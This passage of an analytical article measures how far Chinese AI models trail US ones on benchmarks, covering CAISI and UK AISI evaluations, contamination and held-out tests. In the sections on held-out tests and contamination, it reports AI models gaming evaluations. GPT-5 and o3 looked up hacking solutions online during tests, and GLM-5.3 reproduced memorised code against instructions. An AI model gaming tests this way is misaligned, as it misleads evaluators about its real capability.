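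By late November 2026 the analysis was also almost a year out of date. The newest model in its data is Google's Gemini 3 Flash, from 17 December 2025. At that point the highest Chinese score was 145.3, still below the 146.8 scored by OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025.

The table applies the same one-point rule to more recent data, from Epoch AI in September 2026. It covers five Chinese models on their release days and shows both ways of counting.

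| Chinese model | Released | Points behind US frontier | Months since last US model it matched | Months since first US model ahead of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 3.0 | 4.3 (o1-mini) | 1.1 (o1) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 4.2 | 6.7 (o3) | 4.9 (o3-pro) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 6.9 | 7.6 (o3-pro) | 5.7 (GPT-5) |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May 2026 | 8.2 | 6.0 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 5.2 (GPT-5.2 Pro) |
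| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 5.2 | 5.3 (GPT-5.3 Codex) | 4.4 (GPT-5.4 Pro) |

The earlier analysis found no Chinese model that had passed o3, but Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking now counts as level with it. The model itself hasn't changed. Its revised score of 146.1 is just within a point of o3's 147.1. When a rule has a sharp cut-off, small revisions like this one can change the result.

When the leader is improving slowly, a small gap in points can correspond to many months. Kimi K2 Thinking was closer to the US frontier than Kimi K3 in points, but further behind in months, because the frontier rose by only 3.2 points in the six months from o3 to GPT-5 Pro, then by 12.2 points in the following eight months.

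The lag, counted daily, grew from 5.3 months with Kimi K3 to 6.8 months by 1 September, because no newer Chinese model in the September data scored higher than K3. That is close to the old average of seven months, so the fall in July looks less like a lasting change.

### Fitting trend lines

The **trend lag** is the horizontal distance, in months, between lines fitted to the two countries' best scores over time. Scaling01 prefers it to counting the months between releases because it doesn't favour either neighbouring model and it shows how fast the gap is changing. But the result depends on the type of line fitted, and a line smooths over sudden changes in the rate of progress.

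Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the American frontier from September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, to June 2026. The line rises by 14 points a year. Using the same scores, a similar line through the 12 Chinese models that set a national record, from R1 to Kimi K3, rises by about 10.7 points a year.

The lines have different slopes, so the distance between them grows. On the day of R1's release, the Chinese line was 3.4 months behind the American one. On the day of Kimi K3's release, the Chinese line was at 154.2, which the American line had reached around 21 November 2025, so the trend lag was 7.8 months.

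But Kimi K3 scored about 3 points above the line fitted to Chinese models, and was only 5.1 months behind when compared directly with the American line. China's best score rose by 9 points between Kimi K2.5 in January and Kimi K3 in July, much faster than the fitted rate. Twelve models are too few to tell whether Chinese progress sped up in 2026 or Kimi K3 was just an unusually good release. If progress did speed up, a straight line fitted from early 2025 overstates the lag; otherwise, the line may be the better guide.

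The same gap also gives different backward-looking and forward-looking lags because the two slopes differ. Kimi K3's 5.2-point gap to Claude Fable 5 is 4.4 months of progress at the American rate and 5.8 months at the Chinese rate.

### Open-weight models are a different comparison

Some of the lags journalists quote for China are lags between open-weight and closed models. Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the frontier by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. The average gap was 8 ECI points, with a 90 per cent interval of 7 to 11.

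At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap should equal nearly seven months. It could be more, since Epoch AI likens the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The published figure is only four months because of the rule for deciding when an open-weight model has caught up.

The rule accounts for uncertainty in the scores. Epoch AI repeatedly draws a new set of benchmark results at random from the existing ones, so that some results appear more than once and others drop out, and refits the index each time. An open-weight model counts as having caught up with an older closed model if it scores higher in at least 5 per cent of the refits, even if it scores lower in all the others.

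When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's central score to be higher, the average lag grew from four months to six. The remaining difference between six months and nearly seven probably arises because the actual American releases didn't follow a straight line.

Four months is a reasonable answer to how far back we have to go before we can no longer be confident that the closed frontier was better. It isn't a best estimate of when closed models reached the same level. The rule treats the follower as level when the difference is uncertain, so noisier scores produce a shorter lag. If Epoch AI ran many more tests on each model and the central scores stayed the same, the figure would probably rise from four months towards six.

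In an earlier estimate, from October 2025, Epoch AI put the gap since January 2023 at three months and about 7 points. It compared those 7 points to the gap between o3 and GPT-5, but in the edition used for the 2026 estimate, those two models are less than 3 points apart. Because the scale changed, the rise from 7 to 8 points isn't good evidence that open-weight models fell further behind.

The open–closed gap is usually similar to the US–China gap, since most leading open-weight models are Chinese, but either gap can be larger than the other. In July 2024, the best open-weight model on the ECI was an American one, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which scored 129.0. The best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, scored 125.3. An average open–closed gap that goes back to 2023 partly measures how far Meta was behind OpenAI. This is probably one reason Epoch AI's average open–closed gap was three months,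 while its average US–China gap over almost the same period was seven.

For two months in the early summer of 2026, the open–closed gap was instead larger than the gap between the countries. China's best model on the ECI was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, which was closed. The best open-weight model, first Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and then Z.ai's GLM-5.2, scored between 1.5 and 2.6 points lower. The two gaps became the same again in July, when Kimi K3 was both the best Chinese model and the best open-weight one.

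Epoch AI says its figure may be too low because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and because closed developers don't always release their best models. Both reasons could also apply to the US–China lag.

### How far behind was Kimi K3?

When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, some of its results suggested that China had caught up. The company published scores on 35 benchmarks, and Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Scaling01 argued that these benchmarks were too narrow a selection to support a claim about overall ability. Twenty-four tested vision or agentic work, and none tested cybersecurity, biology or the handling of very long documents.

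Scaling01 calculated the lag on two broader indices. The table gives the results, together with one that uses the score Epoch AI published later.

| Method | Lag in months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, between neighbouring US models | 1.2–1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis index, trend | 2.9 |
| Preliminary ECI, between neighbouring US models | 4.4–5.3 |
| Preliminary ECI, trend | 6.1 |
| Epoch AI's September ECI, between neighbouring US models | 4.4–5.3 |
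| Forward-looking, to match Mythos Preview, on Moonshot's trend | 8.6 |
| Forward-looking, to match Mythos Preview, on China's trend | 11 |

The choice of index accounts for much of the spread. Kimi K3 is about 1.5 months behind when the gap is interpolated on the Artificial Analysis index. According to scaling01, work with agents and short coding tasks make up 58 per cent of that index, and the weights don't reflect how difficult each test is. Scaling01 considers it a measure of everyday usefulness and prefers the ECI for general capability. That seems fair, although a company choosing a model for office work might care more about everyday usefulness.

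The two indices also lead to opposite forecasts. If scaling01's trend lines continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027 but never catch up on the ECI. Both forecasts extrapolate far from short trends, so neither deserves much confidence.

Epoch AI hadn't published an ECI score for Kimi K3 when scaling01 wrote the article, so the analyst estimated a score of 155.5 from Epoch AI's early results and Moonshot's own tests. The score in Epoch AI's September data was 157.3. The range of 4.4 to 5.3 months stayed the same, because both scores fall between those of GPT-5.3 Codex (5 February) and GPT-5.4 Pro (5 March), but the interpolated lag fell from 5.3 months to 4.9.

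The range of 4.4 to 5.3 months is too narrow. It covers the uncertainty about which American model to count from, but not the uncertainty in Kimi K3's score, whose 90 per cent interval is five points wide. Interpolation gives a lag of about 7.3 months at the bottom of that interval and about 3.8 months at the top. These figures are rough because they treat the American scores as exact, but four to seven months is a more realistic range for Kimi K3's lag at launch.

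The forward-looking estimates have a different target, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026 through a programme called Project Glasswing. The analyst Scaling01 had no Epoch AI score for it, so they converted a result from Anthropic's own version of the index and got about 161, with a 90 per cent interval of 158 to 166. Mythos Preview does not affect Kimi K3's backward-looking lag, because Kimi K3 scored well below it.

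China's fitted line reaches 161 on 7 March 2027, 11 months after the launch of Mythos Preview. The uncertainty in the line gives a range of roughly nine to 14 months, not counting the uncertainty about Mythos Preview's score. The individual lines for Moonshot and Z.ai reach 161 sooner, on 23 and 31 December 2026 respectively, both a little under nine months after the launch.

Those figures count from April, when Anthropic launched the model. Counting from the release of Kimi K3 in July subtracts the 3.3 months that had already passed, leaving 7.7 months on China's trend and 5.3 on Moonshot's. The figures from April measure how long China took, or will take, to reproduce an American advance, while the shorter ones measure how much of the lead was left in July. The difference is easy to miss when a headline says only that China is "11 months behind".

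### Estimates from the autumn

Newer figures are harder to interpret because less is known about how they were calculated. In November, Tom's Hardware reported a gap of six to seven months between Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, which it attributed to Epoch AI, but the article doesn't describe the method. The figure appears immediately after a discussion of Chinese models' weakness in cybersecurity, and the article suggests that the same pattern could spread to other fields, so the comparison may not cover overall ability. It also concerns only two models. The figure is close to the 6.8 months for Kimi K3 at the start of September, but that is weak confirmation unless both figures measure the same thing.

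Mozilla's estimate of three to six months dates from September 2026 and describes how far open-weight models were behind the frontier. Tom's Hardware applied it to China because many Chinese models have open weights. That was a reasonable approximation at the time, when the strongest open-weight models were Chinese, but it would become unreliable if an American company released a better open-weight model or if Chinese companies kept their best models closed.

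The nine-month figure in the same article is a projection. Tom's Hardware starts from Mozilla's estimate of three to six months and suggests that the lag could reach nine if American companies' defences against distillation slow Chinese developers further. The article doesn't explain how it reached the higher figure. The projection may prove right, but it isn't evidence that Chinese models were already nine months behind in November.

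## Self-reported results and held-out tests

The first benchmark scores for a new model usually come from the company that made it. DeepSeek's own results for V4 Pro, which it previewed on 24 April 2026, put the model about level with American models released two months earlier. A week later CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put it level with a model released eight months earlier. Both sets of scores could be accurate, because the overall comparisons used different tests. DeepSeek chose which results to report and could have prepared for those tests, while some of CAISI's tests were secret.

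### How preparation changes a gap

**Contamination** is the presence of test tasks or their answers in a model's training data. It can easily happen by accident, since developers train on huge amounts of internet text, including benchmark questions and solutions that people have posted. A contaminated model may recall an answer instead of working it out, so its score overstates how well it would do on a new problem.

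The effect on the gap between two countries depends on whose models have seen the tasks. Suppose an American model can solve 80 per cent of a benchmark's tasks without memorising them, and a Chinese model 50 per cent. The table shows what happens if a model memorises a random fifth of the tasks and always gets those right.

| Who has memorised a fifth of the tasks | US score | Chinese score | Gap in points |
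|---|---|---|---|
| Neither model | 80% | 50% | 30 |
| Both models | 84% | 60% | 24 |
| Only the Chinese model | 80% | 60% | 20 |
| Only the US model | 84% | 50% | 34 |

The gap in scores shrinks even when both models have memorised the same tasks, because the weaker model had more wrong answers to correct. So a small gap on an old public benchmark is weak evidence that the models are equally capable, even if contamination is no worse in one country than in the other.

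A developer can also **train towards known tests** without copying any of their tasks, by buying or writing large numbers of similar ones. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert discusses "benchmaxxing", or focusing a model on test sets until its real-world performance differs meaningfully from its scores. He thinks a mild form is standard in the industry, and that many companies buy training data for benchmarks they are behind on. He suspects that Z.ai cares slightly more about public benchmarks than OpenAI or Anthropic do, because its scores directly affect its share price. He still believes Z.ai's published scores for GLM-5.3 are real, but thinks the model is probably narrower than its American rivals.

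These two beliefs are compatible. A model that trains on thousands of software repairs gets better at repairing software, and a benchmark of such repairs will correctly measure the improvement, but the model may not have improved as much at other tasks. If Chinese developers concentrate more on popular benchmarks than American developers do, the gap on those benchmarks will be smaller than the gap in general ability.

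A **held-out test** uses tasks that were not public, so developers could not train on them. If a model does much worse on held-out tasks than on public tasks of the same kind and difficulty, the likely cause is contamination or training towards the public test. However, the two sets of tasks often differ in kind or difficulty, which could also explain the gap.

Models also sometimes find answers during a test. In 2025, CAISI searched its records for such cases and found three in which GPT-5 solved a hacking challenge by looking up a solution online, and one in which OpenAI's o3 did. It found none among the DeepSeek and Alibaba models it checked on that benchmark. Such cases are few, but they make the American lead look slightly larger than it is.

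### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. It chose its overall set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick tests based on V4's results.

Two of the nine benchmarks were held out. The ARC Prize Foundation supplied one, the "semi-private" part of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. CAISI built the other, PortBench, in which a model must rewrite a working command-line program in a different programming language. The score is the percentage of hidden test cases that the new version passes.

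| Field | Benchmark | Held out | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | No | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | No | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | Yes | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | No | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
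| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | No | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Yes | 79% | 63% | – | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | No | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | No | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | No | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |

CAISI estimated V4's score on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 difficult hacking challenges, from a sample of them.

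In mathematics, V4 nearly matched the best American model. It scored 97 per cent on OTIS-AIME 2025 and GPT-5.5 scored 100, a difference of about one problem on a 30-problem test. On PortBench, V4 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78, a 34-point difference that is far too large to be chance. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, gives those two scores margins of 5.4 and 2.6 points, which appear to be standard errors.

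On CAISI's overall scale, where 400 points mean tenfold odds, V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are therefore higher by a factor of

10<sup>460/400</sup> ≈ 14

Both scores have a margin of error of 28 points. If the errors are independent, the factor is somewhere between 11 and 18.

The 14-fold difference in odds applies to a single task, while a benchmark mixes easy tasks with hard ones. This is the main reason that the totals in the table imply a smaller difference, a factor of only 4.5 even on PortBench. Suppose V4 solves 99 per cent of the tasks in the easy half of a benchmark and 5 per cent in the hard half, for a total of 52 per cent. With 14 times the odds on every task, GPT-5.5 would solve nearly all of the easy half and 43 per cent of the hard half, for a total of 71 per cent. The odds calculated from those totals differ by a factor of only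 2.3. On tasks where V4 has an even chance of success, though, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93 per cent of the time.

The eight-month lag comes from CAISI's judgment that V4 is about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. DeepSeek's own results put V4 about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. On CAISI's scale, Opus 4.6 scored 999, which means its odds of solving a given task are about three times V4's.

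CAISI's December 2025 report on Kimi K2 Thinking gives GPT-5's scores on four of the benchmarks in the table above. V4 did better on all four: 74 per cent against 63 on SWE-Bench Verified, 90 against 87 on GPQA, 97 against 92 on OTIS-AIME and 96 against 92 on SMT. CAISI may have changed its test conditions since then, so the comparison is rough. But if V4 was only as capable as GPT-5 overall, it must have done worse on other tests, most likely those of hacking, abstract reasoning and porting software.

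### Contamination or harder tasks

Contamination looks like a good explanation when we compare V4 with Claude Opus 4.6. On the six public benchmarks outside cybersecurity, V4 averages 88 per cent and Opus 4.6 averages 87. On the two held-out tests, V4 is 16 and 17 points behind. We would expect these results if V4 had learned the public tests and Opus 4.6 had not.

But the held-out tests also involve different work. None of the public benchmarks in the table resembles ARC-AGI-2, and rewriting a whole program is usually a longer job than fixing one fault, as in SWE-Bench Verified. V4 was also 14 points behind Opus 4.6 on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public, so secrecy can't explain that gap. DeepSeek hadn't reported a score on that test and may never have trained towards it, so training effort could still be part of the explanation.

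The score of GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, falls by 32 points between SWE-Bench Verified and PortBench, close to V4's fall of 30. Opus 4.6 falls by 19 points and GPT-5.5 by only 3. The simplest explanation is that PortBench is harder and separates strong models from weaker ones, whatever their country of origin. GPT-5.4 mini might be contaminated too, but then contamination would not be specific to Chinese models.

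CAISI had found a similar pattern in 2025, mostly with public tests. In September, it compared DeepSeek's R1, an updated R1 and V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. In December, CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but only a modest improvement on V3.1. Kimi beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test, by 93.1 per cent to 91.8, and was within a point of it on MMLU-Pro. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges with many solutions online, Kimi scored 40.0 per cent, compared with 73.5 for GPT-5.

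Irregular, an AI security company, found more direct evidence of memorisation when it tested GLM-5.3 in the autumn of 2026. According to Reuters' *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns*, the model repeatedly reached correct answers by reproducing computer code from memory, which Irregular had told it not to do. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that memorised code contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, and that closed models have behaved in the same way. We cannot infer from one Chinese model's results how much memorisation changes the gap, since American scores may be inflated as well.

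A better experiment would pair each public benchmark with new, private tasks of the same kind and difficulty, then run both countries' models on both versions. Until someone does this on a large scale, the most likely explanation for V4's results is that preparation raised its scores on some public tests and that it was also weaker at long software tasks, hacking and abstract reasoning. Whatever the cause, PortBench is probably a better guide than SWE-Bench Verified for a company that wants to give V4 an unfamiliar programming job.

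### Errors that make a model look weaker

Mistakes by a tester usually lower a model's score. Open-weight models are particularly at risk because testers often have to run these models themselves, and a faulty setup can make the answers worse without any obvious sign.

CAISI ran V4 on Nvidia H200 and B200 chips with the settings that DeepSeek recommends. To check for faults, it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond. The match is evidence that the model was running properly, but GPQA consists of multiple-choice questions, so the check could miss a fault that appears only in long runs with software tools, the kind of work where V4 did badly.

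Scores also depend on the prompt. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, the model's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without a prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. That is a big effect for models near the top of a test, where a fall from 97 to 90 per cent cuts the odds of success from about 32:1 to 9:1.

An agent also needs a large enough token budget. CAISI gave each model up to a million "weighted tokens" for a PortBench or CTF-Archive task, and half a million for a SWE-Bench task. Every token the model writes counts in full, and each new token it reads counts at 23 per cent. Everything it reads, including the conversation so far, which it rereads at each step, counts at a further 2 per cent. A model that writes 300,000 tokens, reads 200,000 new ones and reads 10 million in total, including rereading, uses 300,000 + 46,000 + 200,000 =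 546,000 weighted tokens, which is over the SWE-Bench limit. A model that uses more tokens to do the same work will reach the limit sooner, even if its tokens are cheap.

The agent software, which passes commands from the model to the computer and returns the results, can also limit a model's score. CAISI used the same fairly basic agent for PortBench, CTF-Archive and SWE-Bench, whereas developers often build agent software to suit their own models. CAISI says its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in prompts, agent software and token budgets.

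Testing every model under the same conditions makes the comparison fairer, but those conditions may suit some models better than others. This could easily account for a few points of the gap between V4 and GPT-5.5. To account for the whole gap on PortBench, the conditions would have to have lowered V4's score by 34 points more than GPT-5.5's, which seems unlikely given the checks CAISI made.

### The dispute over CAISI's method and impartiality

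Outsiders cannot inspect PortBench, so they have to trust CAISI that the tasks are sensible and the marking works. This is a weakness, though publishing the tasks would let developers train on them. CAISI could reduce the problem by releasing tasks once it has replaced them. V4 was about as far behind on ARC-AGI-2, which CAISI did not write, and this gives some independent support for the PortBench result. Anyone with enough computing power can also download V4 and test it on their own private tasks.

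Held-out tests also vary in how private they are. CAISI notes that a limited number of outside parties may have seen the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. By July, and probably earlier, CAISI was running Chinese open-weight models on its own servers but reaching OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through online services. Using those services sends test questions outside CAISI's control, so leaks are more likely to help American models than Chinese ones. Nothing in CAISI's reports suggests that a company has trained on these tasks.

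Critics also object that CAISI belongs to a government that wants American companies to lead. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI probably has a political agenda. The September 2025 report gave critics good reason to think so. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the results by saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind".

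Lutnick's language is a reason to read the scores separately from the press release, but it doesn't show that the scores are wrong. Some of CAISI's later findings favoured China. For example, it found V4 cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability, on five of the seven benchmarks where it compared costs.

Cybersecurity offers the best outside check, because several organisations have tested the same models. CAISI found GLM-5.2's hacking ability comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.6, and UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, found the same on its own short tasks. The two institutes are not entirely independent, since they later assessed Kimi K3 together.

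Reuters reports that NIST, CAISI's parent institute, estimated GLM-5.3's cyber lag at about four months. Epoch AI found a larger lag. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on a cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index. Tom's Hardware probably took its figure of six to seven months from this comparison, which doesn't measure overall ability. If CAISI were exaggerating China's lag, we would expect NIST's estimate to be larger than Epoch AI's.

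CAISI's decision to weight five fields equally is open to question for another reason. It makes ARC-AGI-2 count as much as all three mathematics tests in the table above combined. If each field has equal weight, the simple averages are 83 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 63 for V4, a gap of 20 points. If each benchmark has equal weight, they are 87 and 72, a gap of about 14 points. Simple averages are cruder than CAISI's method, but V4 is behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 with either set of weights.

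The choice of tests can also change between reports. In July, CAISI used 15 benchmarks, none testing abstract reasoning, and matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, a model only six months old. Yet GLM-5.2 scored within about two points of V4 on every software, science and mathematics test in the table above. It was better at hacking, but leaving out ARC-AGI-2 may also have shortened the measured lag. Fixing the tests in advance stops an evaluator from choosing them to suit one result, but it doesn't make a lag measured in May comparable with one measured in July.

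The statistics are also open to doubt. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that data from AI benchmarks often differ from those from human exams. For example, CAISI had data on 35 models, while a large exam may have thousands of candidates. A single ability score also poorly describes a model that scores 97 per cent on one test and 44 per cent on another. The 28-point margin on V4's score probably doesn't include the error from that simplification.

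The Decoder also objected that CAISI's chart showed a widening gap, while Artificial Analysis's index showed a roughly steady one. CAISI's written findings are more cautious than its chart. In them, CAISI claims only that the American frontier tends to lead by roughly eight months. Part of the disagreement may come from the scales. Raising a score from 50 to 60 per cent multiplies the odds by 1.5, while raising it from 80 to 90 per cent multiplies them by 2.25. If both countries' scores rise, the gap can therefore widen in odds while staying steady in points.

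The two organisations also emphasise different work. Agentic and short coding tasks made up more than half of Artificial Analysis's index in the summer of 2026, whereas hacking and abstract reasoning made up two-fifths of CAISI's score for V4. Chinese models could keep pace on agentic and coding tasks while falling behind on hacking and abstract reasoning. Epoch AI's index, which uses another selection of tests, partly supports CAISI's finding. It also shows the gap widening until March 2026, but the gap had roughly halved by the time Kimi K3 came out in July. The widening in CAISI's chart was therefore probably real, but much of it had disappeared by midsummer.

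## Why the gap differs between fields of work

An overall lag is an average across fields, and the gap between American and Chinese models varies by field. If Chinese models were level in two fields, four months behind in a third and eight months behind in two more, the average lag would be four months, which would be accurate only for the third field. Governments may also care much more about some fields than others. For example, a figure that combines hacking with web design is of little use to an agency that protects power stations from hackers.

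CAISI's July 2026 assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 found a different gap in almost every field. Overall, the model was about level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In hacking, it was level with Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. But on PortBench, the secret test of rewriting a program in another language, it scored 42 per cent. Opus 4.8, released less than three weeks before GLM-5.2, scored 61 per cent, and Opus 4.6 had scored 60 per cent in CAISI's earlier tests.

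| Field | Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | ExploitBench | 21% | 38% | 41% | 57% |
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39% | 48% | 71% | 66% |
| Software engineering | PortBench (held out) | 42% | 61% | 78% | 80% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 75% | 87% | 81% | 90% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 75% | 80% | 79% | 83% |
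| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 91% | 91% | 96% | 93% |
| Mathematics | Average of three school competitions | 97% | 97% | 98% | 97% |

Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2 was roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but cited the PortBench result as evidence that the model was well below even Opus 4.6.

How much wider the gap is on the secret test, PortBench, than on the public one, SWE-Bench Verified, depends on which American model we compare with GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 trails Opus 4.8 by 12 points on SWE-Bench Verified and 19 on PortBench, but Opus 4.8's odds of success are about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both tests. The gap in points is larger on PortBench because that test is harder. GPT-5.5's odds, however, are 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on SWE-Bench Verified and 5 times on PortBench. These ratios are rough,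 since PortBench counts test cases passed rather than whole tasks. They suggest that GPT-5.5 is unusually good at porting software and that GLM-5.2 is bad at it.

### Hacking

UK AISI tests hacking separately because defenders often get access to the best closed models first, and the lag is roughly the time they have to prepare before anyone can download a similarly capable model without the same safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the lag at four to seven months. AISI had measured six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

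The study used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from those a technically minded beginner could do to those that need more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The second was the "cyber range", a simulated computer network that a model has to attack in a long series of steps. The main range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

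| Chinese model | Level on short tasks | Lag | Level on The Last Ones | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

Both models were further behind on the long test. DeepSeek's model did worse on it than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had been behind the frontier in hacking even when it was new. The upper figure in "four to seven months" therefore applies only to GLM-5.2, and DeepSeek's lag on the long test was longer. The evidence that the gap has narrowed since 2025 is fairly weak because it includes only two models from 2026, although the short-task results suggest that it has.

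AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long task. AISI also did little to tune its set-up for the open-weight models, so it has probably underestimated them slightly.

The fixed token limits also don't account for price. On short tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. In a comparison at equal cost, DeepSeek's model would have had many more attempts.

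The institute warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from these results. It also says they don't indicate how soon open-weight models will match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. GLM-5.2 had caught up with a model from February, but it scored 21 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 57 per cent for Mythos Preview. The four-month lag on short tasks doesn't show how long open-weight models will take to close that gap.

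The British and American government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together soon after Moonshot announced it on 16 July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests, ExploitBench and The Last Ones. ExploitBench is a public set of 41 tasks based on known flaws in the Chrome browser, and models earn marks for each milestone they reach. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the average score for US models on ExploitBench.

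| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| ExploitBench tasks on which the model reached the highest milestone | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete runs of The Last Ones | – | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

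K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2, released a month earlier, and clearly worse than the American models. Its average of 17 steps includes its one complete run, so the other nine attempts must have averaged about 15 steps. The complete run still matters because only four publicly released models, all closed, had finished the range before. The range is easier than a well-defended network because it has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

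UK AISI and CAISI also placed K3 on a chart of overall hacking ability, but they estimated its position from ExploitBench alone. They used more tasks, of more kinds, to place other models. If K3 is better at other kinds of hacking than at the kind ExploitBench tests, its position on the chart is too low, and its wide margin of error only partly accounts for that possibility. The institutes call the results preliminary and say that the way they had to host K3 limited how many tests they could run.

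The evaluators ran the American models with system-level safeguards switched off, which is the right choice for measuring what each country's models can do. But the public gets those models with the safeguards on, while K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the tasks. For ordinary customers, the American lead in hacking is therefore probably smaller than measured, and it may not exist for tasks that the safeguards block.

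### Mathematics

The school competitions CAISI uses are too easy to show which models are ahead in mathematics. FrontierMath is much harder. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. The model can run Python code while it works and must submit an answer that a computer can check. Tier 4 has 43 exceptionally difficult problems. Epoch AI has published two and kept the rest private.

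The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports, from Epoch AI's data, that Kimi K3 solved only about 39 per cent of Tier 4, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models solved close to 90 per cent. That is about 16 of the 41 problems compared with about 37, and the odds of success differ by a factor of about 14. The sample is small, and K3's score has a standard error of nearly 8 percentage points, but a 50-point gap is far too large to be due to chance.

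According to scaling01, K3 still trailed the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro in early results for FrontierMath as a whole. That puts K3's lag in difficult mathematics above seven months, while a lag of four to seven months seems realistic for K3 overall.

OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems. That access could have helped its models, but it can't explain why Anthropic's models also did so well.

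The token limit may have hurt K3 slightly. A model that has used 660,000 tokens must answer in its next message, and scaling01 says that K3 generally needs more tokens than American models to reach an answer.

Results from before June 2026 don't reliably show how this gap has changed. Epoch AI found errors in 42 per cent of the problems and released a corrected version on 12 June. A wrong answer key usually lowers a strong model's score more than a weak one's, because the strong model would have solved more of the affected problems. The old version therefore probably understated the gap.

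HKU Business School in Hong Kong had found a similar pattern the year before, when it compared 37 models released up to September 2025. ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro was among the best in the world at reasoning that combined text with images, but American models dominated reasoning at the level of the academic Olympiads, with GPT-5 leading by a wide margin.

### Long autonomous tasks

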